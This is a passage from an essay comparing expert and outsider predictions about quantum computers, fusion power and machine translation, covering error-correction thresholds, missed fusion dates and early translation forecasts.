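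However, the theorem holds only under certain conditions, mainly about the noise. Aharonov and Ben-Or assumed that errors are random and independent, or at least that the chance of k errors at once falls off as quickly as if they were. John Preskill, a theoretical physicist at Caltech, debated the subject with Haroche and Landauer at a conference in December 1996. In his written version, *Quantum Computing* (1997), he agreed that codes cannot cope with strongly correlated errors across many qubits, and said that only experiments could show whether real qubits were independent enough. Systematic errors, such as a laser pulse that is always slightly too long, are also worse than random ones because they add up instead of partly cancelling. Preskill estimated that if the threshold for random errors is one in 100,000, the worst systematic errors would have to stay below about one in ten billion,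 though engineers could in principle trace and remove them.

Landauer asked how a code could correct a slightly wrong gate when the code does not record which gate the operator intended. Preskill answered that only a limited set of gates can safely act on encoded qubits, so a slightly wrong gate usually falls between the permitted ones, where the code can detect it. According to Lloyd, the physicist who wrote Landauer's obituary in 1999, Landauer still believed at the end of his life that nobody would build a large quantum computer, but admitted it had become considerably more plausible.

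In 1996, Aharonov and Ben-Or put the error threshold at about one error in a million steps. This looked discouraging because it was roughly the best that physicists thought an ion trap could do. Later codes tolerate an error rate of about 1%. Theorists therefore made the hardware requirement thousands of times less strict without any improvement in the qubits, and a physicist who judged feasibility from the hardware alone would have missed this.

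### What Google measured

The best-known of these later codes is the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid. Its size is given by the code distance d, and a logical qubit (one encoded qubit) of distance d takes $2d^2-1$ physical qubits. A code of distance d can repair $(d-1)/2$ errors, so it takes one more than that, $(d+1)/2$, to defeat it. This is why the logical error rate falls roughly as

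$$\varepsilon_d \propto \left(\frac{p}{p_{th}}\right)^{(d+1)/2}$$

Each time the code distance d goes up by 2, the logical error rate is multiplied by $p/p_{th}$, the ratio of the physical error rate to the threshold. If the physical error rate is half the threshold, each increase of 2 halves the logical error rate. Going from distance 7 to distance 27 takes ten such increases, so the logical error rate falls by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, while the number of physical qubits rises only from 97 to 1,457. If the physical error rate is above the threshold, adding qubits raises the logical error rate.

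Google's first demonstration that a larger error-correcting code could reduce errors showed only a very small gain. Google Quantum AI (2022), in *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit*, reported an error of 2.914% per cycle of correction at distance 5, against 3.028% at distance 3. Two years later Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, reported a much larger gain on a 105-qubit chip called Willow. Each increase of 2 in distance cut the error by a factor of 2.14, and the distance-7 code reached 0.143% per cycle. The encoded qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

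Many useful calculations need an error rate below about one in ten billion. Extending the scaling law from each of Google's results shows how much difference the two years made:

| Google result | Error cut per step of 2 in d | Distance needed for an error of $10^{-10}$ | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.04 | about 1,000 | about 2 million |
| 2024 | 2.14 | 51 | about 5,200 |

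These figures assume that the law holds far beyond the sizes Google tested. To check whether it fails at larger sizes, the team also ran a simpler code, which protects against only one type of error at a time, at distances up to 29. The error rate stopped falling at about one in ten billion. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit roughly 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and the team didn't know why. On an earlier generation of chips, the error rate had stopped falling at about one in a million because high-energy events disrupted the chips about every ten seconds. Redesigned Josephson junctions seem to have fixed that problem.

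Haroche and Raimond were wrong about error correction. One cycle on Willow takes more than 150 two-qubit gates, Willow ran up to 250 cycles in a row, and none of it needed new physics. But Willow only stored a qubit and did not calculate with it. Haroche and Raimond's forecast that large-scale calculations would remain out of reach for the foreseeable future has held for thirty years, longer than most people would have meant by the phrase in 1996. As with Woolley and the Moon, the claim about possibility should be judged separately from the claim about timing.

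### Dyakonov and the amplitudes nobody can count

Michel Dyakonov, a theoretical physicist at the University of Montpellier, kept up the opposition after the threshold theorem. He is an authority on spin, a particle property that some designs use to make qubits, so he counts as an adjacent-field scientist. Dyakonov (2014), in *Prospects for quantum computing*, argued that a useful machine would need at least a thousand qubits, whose state takes $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{300}$, continuous numbers called amplitudes to describe, while the universe contains only about $10^{80}$ protons. Dyakonov (2019), in *When will we have a quantum computer?*, compared controlling all these amplitudes to riding a bicycle with a thousand joints.

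This is the best-known part of Dyakonov's case and probably the weakest. A thousand tossed coins also have $2^{1000}$ possible outcomes, each with its own probability, but nobody has to adjust those probabilities one by one. The operator of a quantum computer works on one or two qubits at a time, and the number of things to control grows with the number of qubits and gates. When Dyakonov repeated the argument in a magazine article, a reply on the blog Computer Architecture Today argued that it would be correct for an analog machine. In a design made of separately corrected modules, the reply said, errors don't compound, as in ordinary computers.

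Dyakonov asked how closely each assumption behind the threshold theorem has to hold, since no physical quantity exactly matches its ideal value. In *State of the art and prospects for quantum computing* (2012), he accepted that error correction could work if the assumptions held closely enough, but he suspected that the required precision would increase with the size of the calculation, which would rule out large machines.

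Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who specializes in the theory of quantum computing, answered Dyakonov's 2012 paper on his blog at New Year 2013, in *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*. He argued that the usual codes can correct a device's drift, like other noise, if it stays below some small constant amount. He thought the theorems were more general than Dyakonov allowed, because they rest on the linearity of quantum mechanics, though he described his own eyes as "inexpert" on the details. He also corrected Dyakonov's claim that error correction slows a computer down enough to cancel the benefit of some quantum algorithms, since the slowdown is far smaller. Preskill, an expert on the details, commented below the post that he had some sympathy with Dyakonov's call for more realistic noise models, and listed two of his own papers that Dyakonov seemed to have missed. But he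 had trouble finding any concrete objection to error correction in Dyakonov's paper.

Some of Dyakonov's predictions were specific enough to check. In 2014 he wrote that going from 5 qubits to 50 presented "hardly surmountable" difficulties, probably because $2^{50}$ is so much larger than $2^5$. Five years later, Google ran an experiment with 53 qubits. In 2012 he predicted that the field was nearing its end because scientific bubbles typically last twenty years, but the field has grown enormously since then. He was right that the official American roadmap, which aimed for 50 qubits by 2012, was too optimistic.

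In 2014 he also challenged theorists to show how they would store a single qubit for 100 or 1,000 times its natural lifetime. Willow has achieved a factor of 2.4, but if the scaling law holds, a distance-17 code with 577 qubits would reach 100. There is little sign so far that the required precision rises with size. Google's rate of detected physical errors rose from 7.7% at distance 3 to 8.7% at distance 7 as the code grew, but the logical error rate still fell, and the team expects the rate of detected errors to level off.

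### Kalai's two arguments

Gil Kalai, a mathematician who spent most of his career at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had studied how random noise affects mathematical functions. He became interested in quantum computers after hearing an enthusiastic lecture at Yale in 2002 that left out the sceptical case. Unlike Dyakonov, he has proposed general reasons why the machines should fail, which he explained in an April 2026 interview with Boger, an executive at the quantum computing company QuEra.

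In his correlated-noise argument, Kalai disputes the main condition of the threshold theorem. He conjectures that when two qubits are entangled, meaning that neither has a state of its own, their errors must also be correlated. Across a large machine, these correlations would produce synchronised bursts of errors that overwhelm any error-correcting code. Kalai calls the conjecture speculative and says it shouldn't change anyone's prior beliefs until experimenters test it.

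Kalai's complexity argument, developed with the computer scientist Guy Kindler, makes no unusual assumption about noise. It concerns the devices of up to a few hundred qubits that people can build without error correction. Kalai and Kindler argue that an ordinary computer can easily reproduce what these devices compute, because noise wipes out everything except patterns that can be written as low-degree polynomials. Such a device could therefore never achieve "quantum supremacy", which means doing some task, useful or not, that is out of reach for ordinary computers. Kalai adds that good error correction requires even less noise than supremacy does, so engineers will be unable to reduce noise enough for either.

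In 2019 Google claimed a result that contradicts a clear prediction of the complexity argument. Its 53-qubit chip ran random circuits and produced samples that, according to the company, a supercomputer would need thousands of years to match. Kalai told Boger that this result, if it stands, "directly refutes my conjecture", but he doesn't think it stands. He and his colleagues have examined the experiment for about six years and consider it inconclusive about both supremacy and the quality of the samples. Other groups have also found much faster ways to simulate the 2019 circuits on ordinary computers, so newer experiments are now better evidence.

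Aaronson thinks these newer experiments have settled the point. In a July 2026 post, *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, he wrote that sampling experiments had "quite clearly" overtaken ordinary computers about two years earlier, barring a breakthrough in classical algorithms. He was most impressed by the company Quantinuum, whose gates are accurate enough that its samples are no longer very noisy. The main drawback of sampling experiments is that checking the samples seems to be as hard for an ordinary computer as faking them. He also listed recent candidates for a verifiable quantum advantage, including simulations of electrons on a two-dimensional grid. In some conditions, the best available estimates for that problem apparently now come from quantum computers. In 1996, Haroche and Raimond had doubted that simulating physics on a few dozen qubits would be worth the effort.

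Aaronson was replying to the philosopher Amit Hagar, who had argued that classical methods matched nearly every claimed advantage of this kind within 18 months. Hagar answered in the comments that the large sampling results depend on extrapolation from cases small enough to check, which fairly describes their weakness. Aaronson and Kalai disagree less about the theory than they seem to. Aaronson agrees that a noisy machine without error correction eventually becomes easy to simulate as it grows, and says the field has known this since the 1990s. They disagree about whether real devices of about 100 qubits can outperform ordinary computers before that happens. The evidence now favours Aaronson, and it no longer depends on the 2019 experiment.

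The correlated-noise argument is harder to judge. Kalai said in April 2026 that error correction results were not yet strong enough to refute either of his arguments, though he called them progress that he had to study carefully. Google's Willow paper reports correlated errors, which made up an estimated 17% of the error budget on a sister chip. The team suspects that these errors explain why the logical error rose less steeply with added noise than the ideal law predicts. The hourly bursts also look a little like what Kalai described. But he predicted correlations between all entangled qubits, strong enough to make error correction fail, and in Google's tests larger codes kept doing better. Nobody seems to have run the experiment on entangled pairs that he asks for, although he thinks fairly small circuits would be enough.

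Kalai recalled that around 2008, colleagues told him that sceptical arguments were causing concern at the US National Science Foundation about investing in quantum computing. He said he replied that the arguments were too weak to change people's beliefs and that the only way to find out was to invest. He still thinks that governments should follow the scientific consensus, which he acknowledges is against him. Aaronson wrote that it would be "shocking and revolutionary" if large quantum computers turned out to be impossible, but conceded that nobody can be certain until one works.

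### When specialists expect a large machine

Experiments have shown that error correction works at the scale of about a hundred physical qubits, but not whether it will keep working at the scale needed for code-breaking or when anyone will build a machine that large. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies risk for the financial industry, has surveyed specialists about the timing every year since 2019. It asks how likely it is that a quantum computer will be able to break, within 24 hours, RSA-2048, a standard form of encryption with a 2,048-bit key.

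| Edition | Specialists | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% | not given in the summary |
| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% | 51–70% |

The figures come from *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2025). Each specialist picks a range of probabilities, and the published range runs from the average of the low ends to the average of the high ends. It therefore doesn't show how much the specialists disagree, and their individual estimates may be spread much more widely.

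The ten-year estimate rose by 9 points at the low end and 15 at the high end in one year. Part of the rise comes from the ten-year window ending a year later. In the 2025 answers, the estimate rises by 21 to 23 points between the 10-year and 15-year questions, or between 4 and 5 points per extra year. The rest could be a real change of mind after results like Willow's, but with panels this small it could also come from a few different people answering. Mosca and Piani both work for evolutionQ, a company that advises on protection against quantum code-breaking, and the specialists they survey have careers in the field. Both facts could push the estimates in the same direction, though neither makes them wrong, and no outside group answered the same question for comparison.

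The estimated size of the machine needed to break RSA-2048 has also been falling. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and the Swedish cryptographer Martin Ekerå estimated that it would take 20 million noisy qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced this to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week, assuming the same error rate. A forecaster who predicted hardware progress perfectly in 2019 but relied on that year's estimate would still have misjudged when RSA-2048 could be broken. Even so, a million qubits is more than nine thousand times as many as Willow has.

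## Fusion dates from specialists and doubts from outside

Most of the dates specialists have given for a large quantum computer are still in the future, but fusion researchers have been giving dates since the 1960s, and many have passed. Experiments have largely supported the researchers' judgment that controlled fusion was physically possible, but they expected power stations decades too early. Their critics included another fusion researcher, a plasma physicist who had moved into energy policy, and policy researchers who estimate what new technologies will cost.

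### From a hot plasma to net electricity

Fusion releases energy when light nuclei join. The easiest reaction to use joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which in practice requires heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from its nuclei. A tokamak uses magnets to hold the plasma inside a ring-shaped chamber, away from the walls. Laser fusion compresses a tiny pellet of fuel so quickly that some of it fuses before it flies apart.

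In a tokamak, the neutron escapes with four-fifths of the energy. The helium nucleus stays in the plasma with the other fifth and helps to keep it hot. In 1955 John Lawson, a British physicist, worked out how well a plasma has to hold its heat for fusion to pay. In one modern form of the Lawson criterion, the heat from the helium must at least match the heat that leaks away:

$$\frac{n^2}{4}\langle\sigma v\rangle E_\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{3nT}{\tau} \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\tau \;\ge\; \frac{12\,T}{\langle\sigma v\rangle E_\alpha}$$

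Here $n$ is the number of nuclei per cubic metre (half deuterium, half tritium), $T$ is the temperature in units of energy, $E_\alpha$ is the energy of one helium nucleus, and $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. The confinement time $\tau$ is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out. At about 160 million degrees and $10^{20}$ nuclei per cubic metre, a density far lower than air's, $\tau$ has to be about two seconds.

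Researchers usually report progress as Q, the fusion power divided by the heating power that enters the plasma. At Q = 5, the helium produced by fusion heats the plasma as much as the external heaters do. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser in California, passed Q = 1 in December 2022 and has since reached about 4. No tokamak has passed 1. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, briefly reached about 0.67 in 1997.

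Q leaves out most of the electricity a machine uses. John Holdren, a physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, counts it in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024). In late 2023 JET produced 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds from 35 megawatts of heating, a Q of 0.33. A power station could have turned that output into about 7 megawatts of electricity, but JET was drawing about 500, so it fell short by a factor of 70. NIF's best shot would have yielded about an eightieth of the electricity that went into it. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the remaining physics problem, because JET had copper magnets, which use far more power than superconducting ones, and NIF's designers weren't trying to build an efficient laser.

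Even so, a power station needs a Q well above 1. Suppose it turns heat into electricity at 40% efficiency, and half the electricity its heaters draw reaches the plasma. Each megawatt of heating takes two megawatts of electricity, and the station generates 0.4 × (Q + 1) megawatts, so its output matches what the heaters use at Q = 4. If the heaters can use no more than a fifth of the output, Q has to be at least 24. Both figures ignore the magnets, pumps and refrigeration. A forecast of "breakeven" can therefore come true long before anyone can sell electricity from fusion.

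### Dates that have come due

In February 1968 Science News reported a forecast by David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT. He thought full-scale development could begin within five years and fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, between 1993 and 2003. In *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, Temming compared this forecast with the outlook in 2018, when optimists hoped for fusion power on the grid in 2040 at the earliest.

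Richard Post, a fusion researcher at the Livermore laboratory in California, was more hopeful still. Post (1971), in *Fusion*, expected the first applications in the 1980s if the research budget grew. He described his predictions as "those of an optimist, but I hope not those of a fool". His optimism had a basis in recent experiments. For years, plasmas had leaked so fast that many researchers suspected a fundamental limit, but a Soviet tokamak had just beaten it easily, holding a plasma at ten million degrees for about ten milliseconds. Post also pointed out that confinement time grows with the square of a machine's size, so if a plasma leaked ten times faster than theory predicted, engineers could make up for it by building a bigger machine.

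*From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy* (Mehlhorn, 2024) reports that leaders at Livermore predicted in the early 1960s that they would reach breakeven with laser fusion by 1973. In 1974 a private company, KMS Fusion, promised electricity on the grid within ten years. It attracted investors, but its experimental results fell far short of what its simulations had predicted.

Official plans came later and were usually more cautious. The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set a target of 1998 for a demonstration reactor in its reference case. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, a panel of mostly physicists and engineers, proposed in its *Final Report* (1990) a demonstration plant by 2025, a commercial one by 2040, and laser ignition before 2000.

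| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore leaders, early 1960s | laser breakeven by 1973 | December 2022 |
| Rose, 1968 | grid power between 1993 and 2003 | none yet |
| Post, 1971 | first applications in the 1980s | none yet |
| KMS Fusion, 1974 | grid power by 1984 | none yet |
| ERDA, 1976 | demonstration reactor in 1998 | none yet |
| Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, 1990 | laser ignition before 2000 | December 2022 |
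| Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, 1990 | demonstration plant by 2025 | none yet |

The schedule for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, has slipped even though the machine is only an experiment and will generate no electricity. When its partners launched the project in 2007, they planned to switch it on in 2016. By 2018 the date was 2025. It is now 2034, according to Physics Today's *Harnessing energy from laser fusion*, and *After Latest ITER Delay, Senators Quiz Fusion Experts over Commercial Reactor Timelines* (McKenzie, 2024) reported that full operations will not begin until 2039. Start-up was therefore ten years away in 2024, a year further off than it had been in 2007, although the machine that starts up in 2034 should be more complete than the one planned for 2016.

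SPARC, a smaller tokamak near Boston, has slipped much less. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spinoff, originally meant to start it in 2025. Blum (2026), in *Fusion power nearly ready for prime time as Commonwealth builds first pilot*, reported that by January 2026 the company expected the first plasma in 2027. In late August Shankland (2026), writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, said SPARC would start operating "in coming months". The company's chief scientist told Shankland that every plasma physicist who reviewed the early design expected it to pass Q = 1 and doubted only the new superconducting magnets. The magnets have since worked in tests, so if his account is fair, the reviewers were wrong about the part of the machine outside their specialty.

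Like a list of wrong "never" predictions, the table includes only failed forecasts. It covers forecasts whose dates have passed, and all of those are wrong because no fusion plant exists. It leaves out a researcher who predicted in 1980 that there would be one by 2050. The table shows that prominent specialists often gave dates that were much too early, but not how typical those dates were.

### Has fusion always been 30 years away?

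Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tried to answer this with a wider search, which found 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that said when fusion would be ready. They fitted curves to the number of years each one gave and concluded that the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away is "proven wrong, technically speaking". Adding each fitted wait for a first plant to the year it applies to gives the date researchers were in effect predicting.

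| Year | Fitted wait for a first plant | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

If forecasters are right, the predicted wait for fusion should shrink by ten years every decade. In these figures, it grew in the first decade, barely changed in the second, and shrank by ten years only in the third. Takeda and colleagues interpret the last change as a sign that progress is accelerating. It could equally mean that researchers have stopped postponing the date. That would be an improvement, but nobody will know for some time whether 2040 is right.

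The straight-line trends show the expected wait falling by 2.5 years per decade for a first plant and 4.3 for a commercial one, but they are weak evidence. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two slopes, but the next sentence and the table give them correctly.) Neither trend is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.17), so scatter alone would fairly often produce slopes this steep. Even if the trends were real, the predicted dates would still be slipping by 7.5 and 5.7 years per decade.

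The curved models fit better and are significant, but they depend on poor data. At least a dozen of the quotations are versions of the joke itself, which the paper counts as forecasts on the grounds that people who repeat it probably agree with it. One comes from a book that the plasma physicist Francis Chen wrote "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away", and the paper recorded it as a forecast of 50 years. Another entry is a date for a burning plasma, an experimental milestone rather than a power plant.

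The early figures for a first plant are especially unreliable because only one of those quotations is from before 2000. That quotation, from 1989, is "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away", which may not be a forecast. The 1992 figure of 19.3 years comes from that remark and a curve drawn through much later ones. The advisory committee's target in 1990 was 35 years away. If the data had included it, the apparent loss of confidence during the 1990s would have been smaller and might have disappeared.

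Peter Turchi, who has worked in the field for 60 years, gives a different version of the joke in *Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022). He recalls that the promised wait for a reactor has always matched the age of the research, growing from 10 years in the early days to more than 50 now. ERDA's 22 years in 1976 and the committee's 35 in 1990 fit this fairly well, but Rose's 25 to 35 years in 1968 do not. People used to make the same joke about electric rockets, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. Turchi suggests that a technology improves quickly when engineers can build, test and rebuild it often. Fusion experiments have been too large and expensive for that. Post's remedy for leaky plasmas had this drawback, since each bigger machine took longer to build and pay for.

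### The money that never came

Many fusion researchers blame the missed dates on a lack of funding. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, writes that for much of its history fusion "was funded at a sub-critical level". He directs Columbia University's fusion centre, so he has a stake in the argument, but readers can check it against the 1976 plan.

ERDA laid out five possible programmes, each with its own budget. With a maximum effort, a demonstration reactor might run around 1990. The 1998 date came from the middle programme, Logic III, and a slower one, Logic II, led to a reactor in about 2005. With a steady level of research and no push for a reactor, one "might never be built". *Data for Figures*, from OTA, the office that then advised Congress on technology, lists actual government spending and price indexes for converting it to 1978 dollars.

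| | Spending 1978–86, in 1978 dollars | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Logic III | about $5.5 billion | 1998 |
| Logic II | about $3.4 billion | about 2005 |
| Actual | about $2.5 billion | none |

Fusion research received less than half the money that the 1998 date required, and the gap widened over time. In 1986 it received about $180 million in 1978 dollars, against a planned $794 million. Congress had passed the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which called for a demonstration plant before the end of the century. GAO (1983) reported that the energy department had not sent Congress the management plan the law required, and that the department blamed funding constraints. By 1985, the department saw less urgency because the energy crisis had eased (DOE, 1985).

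The 1976 forecast was therefore never properly tested, and it should not be counted as either a plain error or a success that politicians prevented. Predicting when fusion will arrive also means predicting whether anyone will pay for it. Fusion researchers were no better placed to do that than Woolley was to predict what a government would spend on reaching the Moon.

Lack of money also doesn't explain the delays to machines that did get built. ERDA planned to start its big test tokamak at Princeton in mid-1981, and it started not long after, in December 1982. Its builders hoped for a Q of about 1, but the machine reached about 0.3 when they finally used deuterium and tritium in the 1990s. NIF cost about $3.5 billion and opened in 2009. Its scientists aimed for ignition by 2012 but took ten years longer, mainly because the pellets did not compress as evenly as the simulations had predicted.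 ITER's partners have committed tens of billions of dollars, and its delays come largely from manufacturing defects and the difficulty of assembling parts made on three continents. More money in the 1980s would probably have revealed these problems sooner, but it is very unlikely to have produced a working power station by 1998.

Private investment now allows something closer to a fair test of fusion dates, because the companies it funds won't be able to blame government budgets if they miss theirs by a decade. Dina (2026), in *Fusion’s best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, reported the latest investment in SPARC's builder, which hopes to have a power plant running in the early 2030s. Another company, Helion, told US senators in 2024 that it was on track to operate a commercial plant in 2028.

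### Who doubted, and what they doubted

The most accurate warning about dates came from the auditors who work for Congress. A year before Congress passed its law, their report, GAO (1979), advised legislators not to look to fusion to solve the country's "near or mid-term energy problems". The auditors could reach this conclusion without knowing more physics than the specialists, because ERDA's own reference case had no demonstration reactor before 1998 and depended on budgets that Congress hadn't approved.

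Lawrence Lidsky raised a different doubt, about whether anyone would want a fusion plant. He was a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, helped run its fusion centre, and was among the advisers ERDA thanked in 1976. In a 1983 article in MIT's Technology Review, "The Trouble with Fusion", he accepted that a deuterium–tritium reactor might work but argued that it would be too expensive and unreliable for commercial use. The neutrons would damage the reactor's structure and make it radioactive, so robots would have to make frequent repairs. The reactor would also be much larger and more complicated than a fission reactor of the same power. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power* makes the same point about size. The association represents the fission industry, but the reasoning is sound, since a thin plasma releases far less power per cubic metre than solid uranium fuel.

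Three physicists and engineers, Parkins, Krumhansl and Starr (1997), went further in a letter to Physics Today headlined *Insurmountable Engineering Problems Seen as Ruling out ‘Fusion Power to the People’*. The headline's claim covers the whole of the 21st century, most of which is still to come. *Commentaries on Criticisms*, a reply to objections of this kind, argues that better materials would make repairs less frequent and that a complex machine can still be reliable. Its main evidence was ITER's engineering design, which had taken about 1,500 person-years and which five review boards had found workable. ITER's later troubles make that evidence look weaker, though a first machine is usually the hardest to build.

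Holdren is hard to classify as an insider or an outsider. He wrote his doctoral thesis on plasma physics, worked on fusion at Livermore in the early 1970s and advised the government's fusion programme until 1994, but he made his name in energy policy. He was also not opposed to fusion research. In 1995 he helped lead a presidential review that recommended significantly more money for it than the House of Representatives voted for, the American Institute of Physics reported. He would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. His reasons are damage from neutrons, the difficulty of breeding and containing radioactive tritium, and the cost of building the plant, which matters far more than cheap fuel. He adds, as few critics do, that he hasn't followed the field closely since 2017.

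Lingxi Tang and colleagues, who study energy and technology policy at ETH Zurich, looked only at cost. In a 2026 paper in Nature Energy they estimated fusion's experience rate, which is how much the cost falls each time the total capacity doubles. Tang told IET that there was "a large discrepancy" between the rates that earlier studies assumed and a sensible range. According to PulseAugur's *Fusion power cost declines may be slower than anticipated, study suggests*, the estimate was 2–8%, against the 8–20% that models often use, and the reason was that fusion plants are large and complex. *Too cheap to meter? (2026)*, a separate review of published cost projections, found that they imply rates above 30%, which it calls "rather optimistic". Small differences in the rate matter a great deal after many doublings:

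| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost of the 32nd plant, relative to the first | Cost of the 1,024th plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% |
| 8% | 66% | 43% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% |

An experience rate alone can't show whether fusion will be competitive, because that also depends on what the first plant costs, and nobody has built one. If the first plants are cheap, slow cost reductions won't matter much. They are a bigger problem for a company that expects to start with expensive plants and cut costs rapidly.

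Of these critics, the auditors doubted the dates; Lidsky, Parkins and his co-authors, and Tang doubted the engineering or the cost; and Holdren doubted both. None of them argued that a plasma could never release more energy than it absorbs. Fusion researchers can't answer questions about dates, engineering or cost with physics alone, so people with other expertise could add something. They also avoided the temptation to be optimistic that specialists feel when they need funding. Specialists have been optimistic about dates in Delphi surveys of other technologies too. So far the sceptics have been right about dates, but their claims about cost remain untested.

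### Cold fusion, where the outsiders made the claim

In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved fusion in a glass cell at room temperature. Fleischmann was one of the world's leading electrochemists, and Pons headed the chemistry department at the University of Utah. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, using an electrode of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. The cell seemed to give off more heat than any chemical reaction could produce, and they concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

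Fleischmann and Pons were working in their own field when they measured heat in such a cell, but explaining it by fusion was a claim in nuclear physics. Nuclear physicists knew from decades of experiments that when two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce a neutron about half the time. One watt of fusion heat should therefore come with almost a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stood beside the cell for long. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 a second, roughly one twenty-millionth of the number expected from one watt. They replied that most of the heat must come from an unknown nuclear process.

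Like Newcomb's case against the aeroplane, the physicists' objection depended on an assumption, in their case that fusion works the same way inside palladium as it does elsewhere. An unknown process could in theory have made that assumption false. But unlike Newcomb, who had never tested his assumption, the physicists had measured deuterium fusion many times, and they also tested the new claim. A group at MIT showed that the gamma rays offered as proof of neutrons had the wrong energy pattern. At Caltech, nuclear physicists worked with Nathan Lewis, himself an electrochemist, who found no excess heat and explained how poor stirring could make a cell seem to produce some.

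Laboratories that had announced early confirmations began to withdraw them within weeks. In November 1989 a panel appointed by the US energy department found the evidence for a new nuclear process unpersuasive. The idea survives under the name "low-energy nuclear reactions", the subject of the Metaculus question described earlier. In 2019 a Google-funded team of about 30 researchers reported finding no sign of the effect in several years of careful experiments.

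## Predictions about machine translation from 1949 to the present

Like cold fusion, machine translation began with outsiders, but it eventually worked. Specialists and outsiders have predicted its success or failure since the late 1940s, and enough time has passed to check most of their predictions.

### Translation as codebreaking

In July 1949 Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed the natural sciences programme at the Rockefeller Foundation, sent about 200 acquaintances *Translation* (Weaver, 1949), a memorandum suggesting that computers could translate. He warned that his ideas might be "patently silly to an expert". They came partly from a wartime story about a mathematician who had deciphered a message of about 100 words without knowing that it was in Turkish, a language he couldn't read. Weaver guessed that the mathematician had relied on statistical patterns, such as letter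 frequencies. If patterns were enough to break a code in an unknown language, a computer might be able to treat a Russian article as an English one in code.

In 1947 Weaver had suggested machine translation to Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who knew both languages and computers. Wiener thought that words in different languages matched too loosely for it to work, and called the mechanisation of language "very premature". Weaver found the reply very discouraging, because he thought Wiener was the right person to develop the idea. Weaver couldn't have asked a specialist in machine translation, since the field didn't exist yet.

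The main difficulty was ambiguity. "Fast" can mean either rapid or motionless, and a computer can't determine which from the word alone. Weaver proposed that it also process N words on either side. The computer couldn't store every possible phrase, since a vocabulary of only 2,000 words allows about $3 \times 10^{16}$ five-word phrases. He therefore wanted researchers to study statistically how much context each kind of word needs.

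Weaver gave no dates, and his claims were fairly modest. He thought perfect translation was almost surely unattainable, but that translation with some known percentage of error was almost surely attainable. He expected technical writing to be much easier to translate than literature, about which he was pessimistic. These judgments look good in hindsight. But the approach he called the most promising was translating through an undiscovered universal language underlying all the others, rather than the codebreaking idea, which he is famous for because it worked.

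### Sixty sentences and a five-year forecast

IBM and Georgetown University gave the first public demonstration of machine translation in New York on 7 January 1954. Hutchins reconstructed the event in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* from press reports and the participants' later accounts. According to most of the reports, an operator who knew no Russian entered more than sixty Russian sentences, mainly about organic chemistry, and the computer printed them in English.

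The system had a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings and six rules. One rule changed the order of words. Russian puts "general" before "major" in the rank of major general, so the dictionary gave each word a code number. When the computer read the code for "major", it looked back for the matching code on "general" and printed the two words in reverse order. Other rules chose between meanings, using the ending of the stem *ugl-*, for example, to decide whether to print "coal" or "angle". The rules worked only for words coded by hand, and the researchers had picked the sentences the system translated.

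Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. He was sceptical about machine translation before he attended the first conference on it in 1952, but he left convinced. At the demonstration he predicted that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He also guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

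Dostert's forecast was hedged and didn't name the areas, but it was too optimistic on any reasonable reading. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), a report to the US government, describes the Georgetown project's attempt to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years' work. People still had to correct the output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones.

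The report also printed output from four newer systems, which was harder to read than the sentences from 1954. This was because the systems now had to translate whole articles that nobody had chosen to suit them, not because the programs had got worse. One system translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Dostert's mistake was to extrapolate from sentences that his own team had selected. He didn't lack expertise, since he had expert linguists and engineers to advise him.

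### The box in the pen

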